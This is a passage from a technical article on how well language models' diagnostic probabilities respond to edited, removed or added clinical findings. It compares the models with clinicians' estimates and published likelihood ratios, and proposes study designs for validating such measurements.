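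The new option described the problem poorly, since the question still contained enough information and only the correct answer was missing. Even so, a removal experiment with a fixed list of diagnoses can also leave the model without a correct answer to choose. If deleting a finding makes an unlisted disease the best explanation, the model may confidently choose a listed one, as Ahmed's model did when it chose impetigo from a list without eczema. The read-outs disagreed sharply here as well. Llama-3's stated confidence averaged 97%, while the token probability of its chosen letter averaged 28%, barely above the 25% expected from a random guess among four options.

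Confidence can also rise too much as evidence accumulates. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) had six models question and examine simulated patients, give a provisional diagnosis, order tests and then give a final diagnosis. The table shows average confidence and the share of cases in which the first-ranked diagnosis exactly matched the correct one.

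| Model | Confidence before and after tests | Accuracy before and after tests | Rise in confidence | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45%, 77% | 17%, 35% | 32 points | 18 points |
| o4-mini | 38%, 78% | 15%, 32% | 40 points | 17 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33%, 59% | 12%, 23% | 26 points | 11 points |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 49%, 70% | 8%, 23% | 21 points | 15 points |
| Qwen 3 | 29%, 47% | 10%, 21% | 18 points | 11 points |
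| Grok 3 mini | 30%, 36% | 10%, 16% | 6 points | 6 points |

Exact matching counts nearly right answers as wrong, which explains some of the apparent overconfidence. But for five of the six models, confidence rose by more than accuracy, so subtracting the earlier confidence from the later one would exaggerate what the tests contributed. The sixth, Grok 3 mini, was overconfident by 20 points at both stages, so the subtraction cancelled its error.

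### An agent with altered records

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on real patients. Its agent, Decision2Care, orders examinations and tests one at a time and gives a probability for every option at each step. On 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases, the agent's final diagnosis was right 86.5% of the time. Its confidence was at least 0.70 in about half of the admissions, and in one full run 98.5% of those diagnoses were right.

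The team then withheld the patient's history. Accuracy fell to 59.4%, and the share of cases above the 0.70 threshold fell to 35.1%. Of the diagnoses above the threshold, 97.5% were still right, so the agent's confidence had dropped by about the right amount. When the team instead replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, accuracy fell to 22.2% and only 4.2% of cases stayed above the threshold. In 84.3% of those cases, the agent's diagnosis matched the original diagnosis.

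The last figure is hard to interpret. For example, the real patient may have had appendicitis, while the edited record describes someone whose scan was normal. The model should give appendicitis a lower probability for the edited record, but we can't tell from the original diagnosis how much lower.

Bao and colleagues also removed one source of information at a time and asked the model for the diagnosis again. Among 37 patients with pancreatitis whose records included the pancreatic enzymes lipase and amylase, removing those results lowered accuracy by 54 points, while removing any other source made no difference. This agrees with the guidelines, which base the diagnosis on laboratory tests.

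The same method helped explain the agent's mistakes. In the four cases where it was wrong with a confidence of at least 0.70, a single imaging report had raised its confidence from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85. Without that report, it gave the right diagnosis in three of the four. A change in confidence can therefore help find the source of an error even when nobody has shown that the size of the change is correct.

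### Why full cases say little about edited ones

Most calibration studies give the model complete cases. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) instead revealed each case in stages, from a single sentence or exchange to the full record, and compared 27 ways of measuring confidence. The results varied widely between sets of cases. Some methods that asked the model for its confidence did well on doctor-patient conversations but did worse than methods based on token probabilities or repeated answers on examination cases. Ren and colleagues tested whether confidence rose with accuracy and whether it distinguished right diagnoses from wrong ones. Neither test shows whether diagnoses given a probability of 30% on a partial record are correct about 30% of the time.

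Models may also fail to detect that a record is incomplete. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a study of psychiatric cases, leading models often gave a diagnosis before they had enough information, and these early diagnoses were less accurate.

Researchers can test calibration directly on edited cases, but the result can be misleading if they check only patients who had the deleted finding. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients with suspected giant cell arteritis have the disease. About 166 of the 1,000 have jaw pain, and 68% of those have the disease. If a researcher deletes the jaw pain from their cases, an ideal model gives these patients a 30% probability of disease. When the researcher checks only these 166 patients, the model will seem to underestimate their risk by 38 points, although 30% is the right answer for someone who doesn't know whether a patient has jaw pain.

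The researcher should instead delete all information about jaw pain from the 1,000 records, including statements that a patient had none. The ideal model's average will then be 30%, matching the 300 patients with the disease. This test would detect a model that treats missing information as a denial, because that model would give 23%, which is 7 points too low.

Perplexity can't be tested in this way because it isn't a probability of disease. Hirosawa and colleagues found that the perplexity of a diagnosis's name separated correct from incorrect diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.666. Counting how many of the name's tokens also appeared in the case description gave an AUROC of 0.570. They suggest scoring each diagnosis against another patient's case as a control, which would help distinguish a diagnosis that fits the patient from one whose name is predictable for any patient.

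### Recalibration and its limits

Researchers can correct some errors without retraining the model. *Temperature scaling* divides the model's scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With two options, this divides the log-odds by T, so T = 2 exactly corrects a model that doubles them. With more options, it divides the log-odds between any two diagnoses by T. *Platt scaling* multiplies the score by a fitted slope and adds a fitted intercept, so it can also correct a constant shift.

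Recalibration can work with little data. Lee and colleagues reduced MedJev's ECE for hospital deaths from 0.286 to 0.007 with a two-parameter correction and 50 to 200 patients with known outcomes. The correction moves every probability, including the edited ones, along the same rising curve, so it didn't change the ranking of patients and can't change the ranking of findings within one patient.

A single correction therefore can't fix a model that gives one finding too much weight and another the right amount. Suppose a model gives jaw pain its published likelihood ratio of 4.9, but gives headache a ratio of 4 instead of 1.33. Correcting the ratio for headache would require a temperature of about 4.9, which would also reduce the ratio for jaw pain to 1.4. An intermediate temperature might improve calibration on average, but it would give both findings the wrong weight.

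Recalibration also can't add information that the probabilities lack. The models that Gao and colleagues tested ranked patients no better than chance, so the best correction would give every patient roughly the base rate. The ECE and the weight of every finding would then be close to zero. Further training can do more, because it changes how the model responds to the evidence. *TRIAGE* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, to reduce a risk model's average ECE from 0.180 to 0.038, and the training also improved the model's ranking of patients.

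A correction is only reliable for the kind of patient and record used to fit it. The two groups of children with suspected appendicitis would have needed quite different ones. Edited records may need their own correction too, which the researcher can fit by deleting the same information from every record in a group of patients with known outcomes. If L and L′ are the model's log-odds for the full and edited cases, the corrected score is

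log-odds change = (a + bL) − (a′ + b′L′)

where a and b are now the fitted intercept and slope for full records, and a′ and b′ are those for edited ones. The intercepts no longer cancel unless they happen to be equal. A model that is well calibrated on full records but underestimates the log-odds by 0.5 whenever a sentence is missing would add 0.5 to the apparent weight of every finding, including irrelevant ones.

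## Intensive-care risk estimates under worsening and improving evidence

Intensive-care patients need repeated assessment, so a model that helps with their care may see its own earlier estimate alongside new measurements. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) separated the effects of the two by first changing the measurements while keeping the earlier estimate fixed, then doing the reverse.

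Zeng and Zhang used data from 2,000 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. Half of the patients later needed invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. Each of these patients was matched with one of the same sex, a similar age and the same type of unit who did not. Zeng and Zhang took snapshots of the records 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, stopping before any ventilation began. For each of the 6,580 snapshots, a model estimated the probability that ventilation would start within the next 24 hours. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its step-by-step reasoning and random sampling switched off. They used seven other models only to compare estimates made with and without the earlier assessment.

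### Worse breathing and better breathing

For the first edit, Zeng and Zhang replaced the newest breathing measurements in 4,545 cases with invented ones. Strong worsening meant 14 more breaths a minute, an oxygen level 7 percentage points lower and 4 more litres of supplemental oxygen a minute. Strong improvement meant the reverse, and the moderate and subtle edits used smaller changes.

| Strength of evidence | Rise after worsening | Fall after improvement | Difference after scaling by room | Log-odds changes if both start from 40% |
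|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 points | 11.7 points | −0.030 | 0.66 up, 0.52 down |
| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points | 0.061 | 1.29 up, 0.90 down |
| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points | 0.158 | 2.16 up, 1.37 down |

The first three results columns show averages from the study, and the last column shows a calculation for one imaginary patient. The risk estimates rose in 97% to 99.9% of cases when the evidence worsened and fell in 87% to 92% when it improved. In almost every case, stronger evidence changed the estimate at least as much as weaker evidence did.

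Text without new information had almost no effect on the estimate. When the new entry stated that no new measurements were available, the estimate didn't change. When the entry repeated the old measurements, the estimate changed by an average of 0.7 points and stayed the same in 97% of cases.

These controls resemble the harmless edits that earlier sections recommend, but they are easier to pass. The model could see its previous estimate and was told to keep or revise it, so it could repeat the number. The result doesn't show that the model would give the same estimate for a reworded record in a new conversation.

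### How the scale changes the finding

On the raw probability scale, the model reacted more to worsening than to improvement, whether the evidence was subtle, moderate or strong. Zeng and Zhang also scaled the changes as MYCIN's certainty factors did, dividing each rise by the largest possible rise from the earlier estimate and each fall by the largest possible fall. After this scaling, the model seemed to react slightly more to improvement when the evidence was subtle, but still to react more to worsening when it was moderate or strong.

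The reversal for subtle evidence could occur even if the model gave worsening and improvement equal weight. Suppose an even-handed reasoner starts at 20%, and its odds double after worsening and halve after improvement. Its estimate rises to 33.3% or falls to 11.1%. The rise of 13.3 points is larger than the fall of 8.9, but the rise covers only 17% of the distance to 100%, while the fall covers 44% of the distance to 0%. The reasoner therefore appears to overreact to worsening when changes are measured in percentage points, and to improvement when they are measured as a share of the available distance. This pattern holds for any starting probability below 50% and reverses above 50%.

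In log-odds, this reasoner's two changes would be equal. Zeng and Zhang don't report log-odds changes, and they can't be calculated from the average changes in probability. The last column of the table converts those averages to log-odds for a patient who started at 40%, for whom the response to worsening would be larger at every edit strength. For a patient who started at 30%, the strong edits would raise the log-odds by 1.96 and lower them by 2.22, so the response to improvement would be larger. Determining which response is larger requires each patient's probabilities before and after the edit.

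When the evidence was strong, the model probably also responded more to worsening than to improvement in log-odds. Zeng and Zhang divided the cases into four groups by their earlier estimates. The room-scaled difference was positive in all four groups and largest, at 0.324, in the group with the lowest estimates. Most of that group probably started below 50%, where a reasoner that responded equally to worsening and improvement in log-odds would have had a negative difference.

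That response could still be correct, because equal and opposite changes in measurements need not be equally strong evidence. For example, a patient might take 18 breaths a minute and have an oxygen level of 96% without supplemental oxygen. The strong worsening edit changes these to 32 breaths a minute and 89% with supplemental oxygen, which describes someone seriously ill. The matching improvement is impossible because the oxygen level can't exceed 100%, the patient has no supplemental oxygen to remove, and 4 breaths a minute would be an emergency.

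Zeng and Zhang kept the edited values within physiological limits, so a patient whose measurements were already near normal could improve much less than they could worsen. Near-normal measurements may have been most common among patients with low risk estimates, which could explain why the difference was largest in that group. Repeating the comparison only for patients with equal room to improve and worsen would help separate a bias in the model from a difference in the evidence.

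### The right direction, but poor predictions

On the unedited snapshots, when the model wasn't given its earlier estimates, its AUROC was 0.545, barely better than chance. Its Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% for every patient.

A model can shift its risk estimate in the right direction almost every time and still predict badly, because the two tests make different comparisons. The edit test compares a patient with an altered copy of the same patient, so the model only has to associate faster breathing and less oxygen with higher risk. The AUROC compares different patients, for whom the model must weigh breathing against everything else in the record. Matching the patients by age, sex and unit also removed differences that could have made prediction easier.

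The low AUROC also casts doubt on the size of the responses. If the strong edits justified a rise of 45 points, natural differences in breathing should have helped the model identify the patients who would soon need ventilation, unless differences that large were rare. Nobody can check the 45-point rise directly, because the edited patients are hypothetical and have no outcomes.

### The pull of an earlier estimate

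For the second edit, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's measurements the same and told the model that its previous estimate had been 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, leaving the rest of the previous assessment blank. Raising the supplied number from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by an average of 26.2 points, about as much as strong improvement in breathing had lowered it. In a second group of 2,000 patients, the same change raised the estimated risk of needing drugs to support blood pressure by 24.5 points.

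Using an earlier estimate would be reasonable if it contained information missing from the record, but the earlier estimates supplied here were invented. Even a genuine one would have added little, because the current record already summarised the previous 24 hours of measurements, which covered the whole stay up to each snapshot.

Showing the model its genuine earlier assessments also increased its error in 46% of later snapshots, and reduced it in 30%. Average error rose in all eight models (4 to 32 billion parameters), by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Zeng and Zhang ran the controlled edits only on Qwen3-8B, so the 26-point effect may be larger or smaller in other models.

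Warning Qwen3-8B that its earlier assessment might be wrong or outdated reduced the pull by only 1.3 points and slightly increased the average error. Zeng and Zhang then tried keeping the model's revisions only when the breathing measurements supporting the change outnumbered those opposing it by at least two. This rule kept the revised estimate for 5.6% of later snapshots, and average accuracy was no better than when the model did not see its earlier assessments.

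### A new conversation for each version

The same effect can distort an experiment that removes a finding. Suppose a model gives a diagnosis a probability of 80% on the full case and would give 40% in a new conversation if one finding were missing. If the researcher instead deletes the finding within the original conversation, the earlier answer of 80% remains in the model's context. In the intensive-care study, each 10-point increase in the supplied estimate raised the answer by about 3 points. If the earlier answer has the same effect here, the model will answer about 52%, and the measured drop will be 28 points instead of 40.

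In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used a non-medical task to test how showing a model its earlier answer affects whether it changes that answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer either shown or hidden. Some of the repeat questions also included advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% when it was shown. It never changed its answer when the first answer was shown and no advice was given.

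When its first answer was hidden, the model overreacted to opposing advice, changing its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. Supporting advice changed its confidence by nearly the right amount. A message such as "actually, her jaw doesn't hurt" could have some of the same effect as opposing advice if the model treats it as a correction. The model would then tend to change its confidence too much because of the correction and too little because it can see its earlier answer. No fixed adjustment can remove both errors, so each edited case needs a new conversation that contains the whole record and doesn't mention the earlier answer or the edit.

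*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) used separate conversations to measure how one new sentence changes the probability a model assigns to an everyday statement. Across 15 model set-ups, including one with Qwen3-8B, the probability moved in the expected direction by an average of 16 to 29 points. In 13 of the set-ups, introducing the sentence with "someone said" instead of "you learned" reduced the change by 2 to 9 points. A researcher who replaces "she has jaw pain" with "she says she has no jaw pain" may therefore change both the finding and how strongly it affects the model's confidence.

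Replacing the old conversation with a summary can also change the result. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models either a list of 64 coin tosses or the number of heads and tails in it. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how much the models changed their predictions. An ideal reasoner would treat the list and the summary as the same evidence, worth 64 tosses. When asked about the next toss, Qwen3-8B treated the list as worth 32 tosses and the summary as worth 13. A model could similarly give a new finding more weight after a summary than after the full record, even if it starts from the same probability. The rest of the case should therefore have the same form in both versions.

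Assessing evidence in a new conversation can't undo the influence an earlier diagnosis had on which evidence was collected. In *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark of simulated consultations, a model in a new conversation assessed the evidence at each turn without seeing the simulated doctor's hypotheses. The lead of the doctor's opening diagnosis over an equally severe second condition still grew from 8 to 16 points during the consultation. The doctor had based its questions on its opening diagnosis, so the transcript contained more evidence for that diagnosis.

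### Adding findings and removing them

When each version of a record is given in a new conversation, adding a finding and removing it again use the same two prompts, so the model's estimate must change by the same amount in both directions, apart from random variation. The two approaches differ only in what else the record contains. Adding findings one by one tests the first with little other information in the record, while removing a finding from a full case tests it alongside all the others.

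The order in which evidence is added therefore matters. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), models judged how urgently patients needed care at five points during a conversation with a nurse. Evidence that followed the patient's opening complaint didn't improve the models' performance. Since the complaint normally comes first, adding evidence in its natural order can't show whether the complaint is so influential because of its content or its position. So the researchers also edited the conversations to separate the two.

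*From Hindsight to Foresight* added up to 12 facts to each of 181 cases, starting with the facts that a model had ranked as most useful after reading the complete case. The average probability of the correct diagnosis rose by 30 points over the first three facts and by 5 over the next three, and later changes were similarly small. The model had ranked the later facts as less useful, but their small effect doesn't prove that they were weak evidence, because they may have repeated information the model already had.

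A second experiment added individual facts to incomplete records that the model had diagnosed incorrectly. The comparison was another fact from the same case that the model had not ranked among the most useful. Across 33 cases, adding the top-ranked fact produced a correct diagnosis 39 percentage points more often than adding the comparison fact. For the third-ranked fact, the difference was 10 points. Whether the top-ranked fact arrived early or late made no clear difference.

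Even when researchers repeated a question in a new conversation, with identical evidence and the sampling randomness set to zero, the model's leading diagnosis changed between 38% and 53% of the time. Some of these changes may have been only in the wording of the diagnosis.

One of the patients was a 50-year-old man with a two-month cough caused by valley fever, a fungal infection. The model diagnosed him correctly when given either of two facts: a tissue sample contained the fungus's characteristic spherules, or he had been hiking near Phoenix, where the infection is common. Because either fact was enough, removing just one from a record containing both might barely change the model's confidence. Without either fact, a positive stain for fungus led the model to the wrong infection, *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, at all five stages at which the researchers added it.

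## Models and clinicians estimating the same probabilities

Doctors also revise their probabilities in response to new evidence, so researchers can give doctors and a model the same patient and compare how far their estimates move. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) did this in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* with GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's leading model and is now long out of date. The study is still useful because it reports estimates from before and after each test, along with reference answers from the medical literature. In one case, the model's probability rose by the right amount even though its estimates implied that the test was nearly three times as strong as it is.

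### Five cases and two sets of answers

The clinicians' answers came from an earlier survey by Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. In 2018 and 2019, 553 primary-care practitioners in the United States, about half of them still in training, filled in a paper questionnaire. They estimated the probability of a disease in each of four patients before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel set the reference answers from published reviews and studies. Rodman and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same questions 100 times.

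A fifth question needed only arithmetic. It described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result in 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. The clinicians' median answer was 95%, and GPT-4's was 2%. GPT-4 could therefore do the calculation when given the numbers, but for the four patients it had to supply the starting probability and the test's accuracy itself.

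Before testing and after a negative result, GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians' in all five cases. After a positive result, it did better in two cases, about the same in two and worse in one. Part of its advantage came from giving similar answers each time. For a 65-year-old man with bacteria in his urine but no symptoms of infection, the correct probability before testing was 0–1%. The clinicians' median estimate of 20% was closer than GPT-4's 26%, but their average error was larger, at 32 percentage points compared with GPT-4's 26, because many of them gave much higher answers.

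### The right rise for the wrong reason

The pneumonia case describes a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a cough with phlegm, worsening breathlessness and quiet breath sounds low on the right side. The test is a chest X-ray.

| Source | Before the X-ray | After a positive X-ray | Rise | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 25–42% | 46–65% | 21–23 points | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 (medians) | 72% | 95% | 23 points | 7.4 |
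| Clinicians (medians) | 80% | 95% | 15 points | 4.8 |

The implied likelihood ratio is the odds after the test divided by the odds before it. GPT-4's estimates were 72% before the X-ray and 95% after a positive result, which are odds of 2.57 and 19, so the ratio is 7.4. This ratio depends heavily on the second estimate. A quarter of GPT-4's answers after the positive X-ray were 92% or lower, and 92% would give a ratio of 4.5, still well above the published 2.6.

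GPT-4 matches the reference when we compare rises in probability, while the clinicians respond too little. Likelihood ratios instead show that both respond too much, with GPT-4 further off. GPT-4 started at 72%, and the same likelihood ratio adds fewer points as the starting probability approaches 100%, so the published ratio would have raised it only to 87%, a rise of 15 points. If a researcher removed the positive X-ray from this woman's record and GPT-4's probability fell from 95% to 72%, the 23-point drop would match the reference rise even though GPT-4 had given the X-ray too much weight.

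A negative X-ray should divide the odds of pneumonia by about 3, but GPT-4's median estimate fell from 72% to 25%, which divides them by almost 8. This excessive drop partly offset a starting estimate that was too high, so GPT-4 ended much closer to the reference answer of 10–19% than the clinicians, whose median was 50%. With the correct likelihood ratio and the same starting probability, GPT-4 would have answered 46% and scored worse.

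The survey's wording may explain some of the excess. Morgan and colleagues point out that real results range from faintly to strongly abnormal, but the survey called them only positive or negative. A doctor who pictures an obvious white patch on the X-ray has reason to use a ratio above 2.6, the average over all positive X-rays.

### Medians and individual doctors

Ratios calculated from group medians only approximate how individual doctors update, because the doctor with the median estimate before a test may not have the median estimate after it. Suppose three doctors raise their estimates from 1% to 50%, from 5% to 30% and from 10% to 80%. The median rises from 5% to 50%, an odds ratio of 19, but the doctors' individual odds ratios are 99, 8 and 36, with a median of 36.

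Morgan and colleagues had each practitioner's answers, so they could calculate the individual ratios. The table compares the median of those ratios with ratios calculated from the published medians. The last column covers o1-preview, a later OpenAI model. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested it on the same cases in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*.

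| Positive test | Published ratio | Clinicians, individual | Clinicians, from medians | GPT-4, from medians | o1-preview, from medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray for pneumonia | 2.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Mammogram for breast cancer | 13–33 | 44 | 19 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Stress test for poor blood supply to the heart | 2.0–2.7 | 21 | 21 | 86 | 2.3 |
| Urine culture for urinary infection | 9 | 9 | 16 | 26 | 51 |

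For the clinicians, the medians give the right ratio in two cases, a ratio about twice too high in another, and one about twice too low in the fourth. The approximation is probably better for the models, whose answers varied less.

The clinicians gave the urine culture exactly its published weight, yet their median probability of infection after a positive culture was 80%, when the reference answer was at most 8.3%. Nearly all of that error came from their starting probability. For the mammogram, GPT-4's final answer of 7.8% fell within the reference range of 3–9%, even though the model had started too high and given the mammogram too little weight. The accuracy of a final probability therefore doesn't show whether the finding was weighted correctly.

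o1-preview's clearest improvement was on the stress test, where its probability of heart disease rose from 5% to 10.9%, within the reference range. GPT-4's had risen from 2.5% to 68.7%. o1-preview did no better than GPT-4 on the strength of the X-ray, and it overweighted the urine culture even more. The journal version, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), describes o1-preview as modestly better than GPT-4 overall on these cases. Morgan and colleagues published the scenarios and reference answers in 2021, so o1-preview may have seen them in training, but its answers on pneumonia and urinary infection show that it wasn't simply repeating the reference answers.

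Newer models had already replaced o1-preview when the journal version appeared in April 2026, and nobody seems to have published the same test with models from late 2026. The clinicians' answers are even older. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the blogger allenlimd objects that five of the six experiments by Brodeur and colleagues compare the model with doctors' results from earlier studies instead of testing doctors alongside it.

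### Why doctors' estimates run high

The practitioners in the American survey overestimated the probability of disease at every stage for all four patients. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) found the same when they interviewed 414 family physicians in Istanbul about six conditions for *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*. The median starting estimate for cervical cancer was 5%, compared with a reference value of 0.01%. For pneumonia, a positive X-ray raised the median estimate from 20% to 85%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 23.

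Morgan and colleagues suggest several causes. Doctors in training and at university hospitals see sicker patients than the ones in the survey. Doctors also remember the diagnoses they missed, and they often prescribe antibiotics when an infection is only moderately likely. In the survey, 72.5% would have treated the pneumonia patient even after a clear X-ray. One participant said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". If doctors don't usually think in probabilities, a stated 80% may mean something closer to "I would treat this" than to four chances in five, and a model trained on their writing could learn to use percentages the same way.

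### Inferring a clinician's weights

The surveys measure the weight of a test result that arrives last. To find the weights that a doctor gives to symptoms and signs, psychologists use *judgement analysis*. They write many short cases in which the findings vary independently, ask the doctor to judge each one, and fit an equation to the answers:

judgement = b₀ + Σ (weight of finding × its value in the case)

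*Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement* (Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues, 2008) traces the approach to mathematical psychology and reviews its use with doctors, nurses and medical students. Conjoint studies apply the same logic to choices or rankings. If the judgement is a probability, the researcher can convert it to log-odds before estimating the weights, which makes each weight directly comparable with the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

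Suppose a doctor gives four invented patients with suspected giant cell arteritis these probabilities:

| | No jaw pain | Jaw pain |
|---|---|---|
| No headache | 10% | 40% |
| Headache | 15% | 50% |

Jaw pain raises the log-odds by 1.79 in patients without a headache and by 1.73 in patients with one. The average, 1.76, is a ratio of 5.8, slightly above the published 4.9. Headache adds 0.43 on average, a ratio of 1.5 compared with the published 1.33. The doctor never had to say how much either symptom mattered. However, the four cases compare present findings with absent ones, so these figures strictly measure the effect of negating a finding. For jaw pain, the published ratios put that effect at 7.2.

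The weight doctors give each piece of information depends on what they are judging. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, general practitioners in Ireland assessing patients with chronic low back pain gave more weight to mobility and current pain when judging how severe the case was, and more to the patient's motivation when judging the risk of future disability. The fitted equations accounted for 78% of the variation in a typical doctor's severity ratings and 71% in the disability ratings, so the doctors were fairly consistent, especially about severity.

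Real cases are harder to analyse because findings occur together. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, used scenarios built from real patients. It compared how strongly each sign correlated with the nurses' judgements and with what actually happened. The researchers warn that when signs are strongly correlated, separating their weights takes many cases, and participants may become bored and change how they judge. Invented cases solve the statistical problem but can describe unlikely patients. Shapley values for models have the same difficulty with unlikely cases.

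The research plan *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* notes that regression weights can predict a physician's judgements accurately without showing what the physician had in mind. Doctors' own accounts of what mattered could therefore differ from their fitted weights, as models' accounts did when the models named one attribute and chose by another. In a possible example from Morgan's survey, the median practitioner didn't lower the probability of breast cancer after a negative mammogram, which implies a likelihood ratio of 1.0. Few practitioners would probably say that a negative mammogram is uninformative. Some may have left the probability unchanged because they started at 1% and saw no lower number to give.

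### How much clinicians disagree

The individual ratios in Morgan's survey varied widely. Among fully trained physicians, the middle half of the ratios for a positive chest X-ray ran from 2.25 to 52.6. The upper figure is partly a result of how the researchers avoided infinite odds, which was to replace answers of 100% with 99.9%. A doctor who moves from 95% to 99.9% has a ratio of 52.6, but if they had used 99.5%, the same doctor's ratio would have been 10.5.

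A coarser scale avoids the infinite odds, but clinicians still often disagree when they use it. In *script concordance tests*, which medical schools use to assess reasoning under uncertainty, test-takers read about a patient and a possible diagnosis, then rate how one new piece of information changes the likelihood of that diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes questions of this kind about 194 real emergency cases, each with three to five candidate diagnoses. Two emergency physicians scored every step independently and chose the same score 52.6% of the time. They agreed more closely on the final ranking of the diagnoses, with a correlation of 0.77.

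Doctors can also disagree when they have an official classification to follow. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 invented patients into three risk categories. Their agreement with the reference answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five of the eleven models matched or beat the clinicians' pooled result of 0.52. A good model would have looked poor if it had been judged by its agreement with only the weakest clinician.

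### The comparison that is missing

Models have taken script concordance tests too. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, by McCoy and colleagues, introduced a set of 750 questions. As ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* reports, the ten models they tested matched junior medical students but fell short of senior residents and fully trained physicians. Mehandru and colleagues evaluated later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on their emergency cases. They score agreement between model and physicians with a weighted kappa:

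κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The penalty for a disagreement is proportional to the distance between the two answers on the scale. If the physicians said +2, a model that answers +1 gets a quarter of the maximum penalty, and one that answers −2 gets the maximum.

These tests come close to comparing the two sets of weights, but they have the model score the new information directly rather than removing it and measuring the change in the model's probability. Other studies have clinicians judge something different, such as written explanations or whether a combination of findings makes sense. Buckley and colleagues had physicians label the key findings in hospital cases as abnormal or explicitly normal, but not score how much each one supported the diagnosis. No published study seems to compare removal scores with clinicians' ratings of the same findings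 in the same patients.

Such a study would need records of real patients whose final diagnosis is known, and diseases whose findings have published likelihood ratios. 100 patients with suspected giant cell arteritis and 100 with suspected pulmonary embolism would be enough to start. A clinician who takes no further part in the study would mark about ten items in each record, including some absent findings and a few irrelevant details.

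At least five clinicians who treat the disease should rate each finding without seeing the model's scores. Using several raters matters because disagreement between them limits the correlation any model can achieve. If the ratings of any two clinicians have a correlation of 0.5, a model that matched the clinicians' underlying consensus perfectly would have a correlation of only √0.5, or 0.71, with a single clinician. The average of five clinicians has a reliability of (5 × 0.5)/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 0.83, so the same model would have a correlation of √0.83, or 0.91, with that average.

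The question for the clinician must match the edit. If the researcher marks jaw pain as unknown, the clinician should answer "How likely is giant cell arteritis if you don't know whether her jaw hurts?" A clinician could take a vaguer question, such as "How important is the jaw pain?", to be about how typical the pain is of the disease, how dangerous it would be to ignore, or how much it changes the diagnosis.

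The order of questions also matters. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked models whether a man or a woman was the doctor at a hospital where the other was a nurse, then told them that one of the two had performed surgery. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a final probability of 100% all 210 times when it was first asked how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, but a median of 95% when it was asked about those rates last. The order affected people's answers less. Clinicians and models should therefore estimate the probabilities before being asked about weights.

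A model can assess the edited record in a new conversation, but a clinician who has read the original will remember it. Showing each version to different clinicians would avoid this but would require many more of them. In Morgan's survey, the middle half of the starting estimates for pneumonia ran from 75% to 90%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.8 in log-odds. With that much variation, measuring one finding's weight with a standard error of 0.2 would take about 33 clinicians for each version. A patient with ten findings has eleven versions and would need more than 360 clinicians. Asking the same clinicians to imagine that a finding is unknown would require far fewer. Testing a few findings with separate groups as well would show how much memory of the full case distorts their answers.

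The model and the clinicians should both give probabilities, with decimals allowed near 0% and 100%, so that the researcher can calculate changes in log-odds. A rank correlation within each patient shows whether the model and the clinicians put the findings in the same order. The correlation would be perfect even if the model's log-odds changes were all twice the clinicians', so the researcher should also report the average difference in log-odds. The agreement between one clinician and the rest, calculated the same way, would show what counts as a good result.

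### Clinicians, published ratios or outcomes

A model that agrees perfectly with clinicians could still share their mistakes. After the positive stress test, GPT-4 estimated a 68.7% probability of heart disease and the clinicians' median was 70%, but the reference answer was 2–11%. The estimate from o1-preview, 10.9%, was within that range. Scoring against the clinicians' median would give GPT-4 an error of 1.3 points and o1-preview an error of 59 points. Script concordance tests have the same weakness, because their right answers are the ones expert physicians chose.

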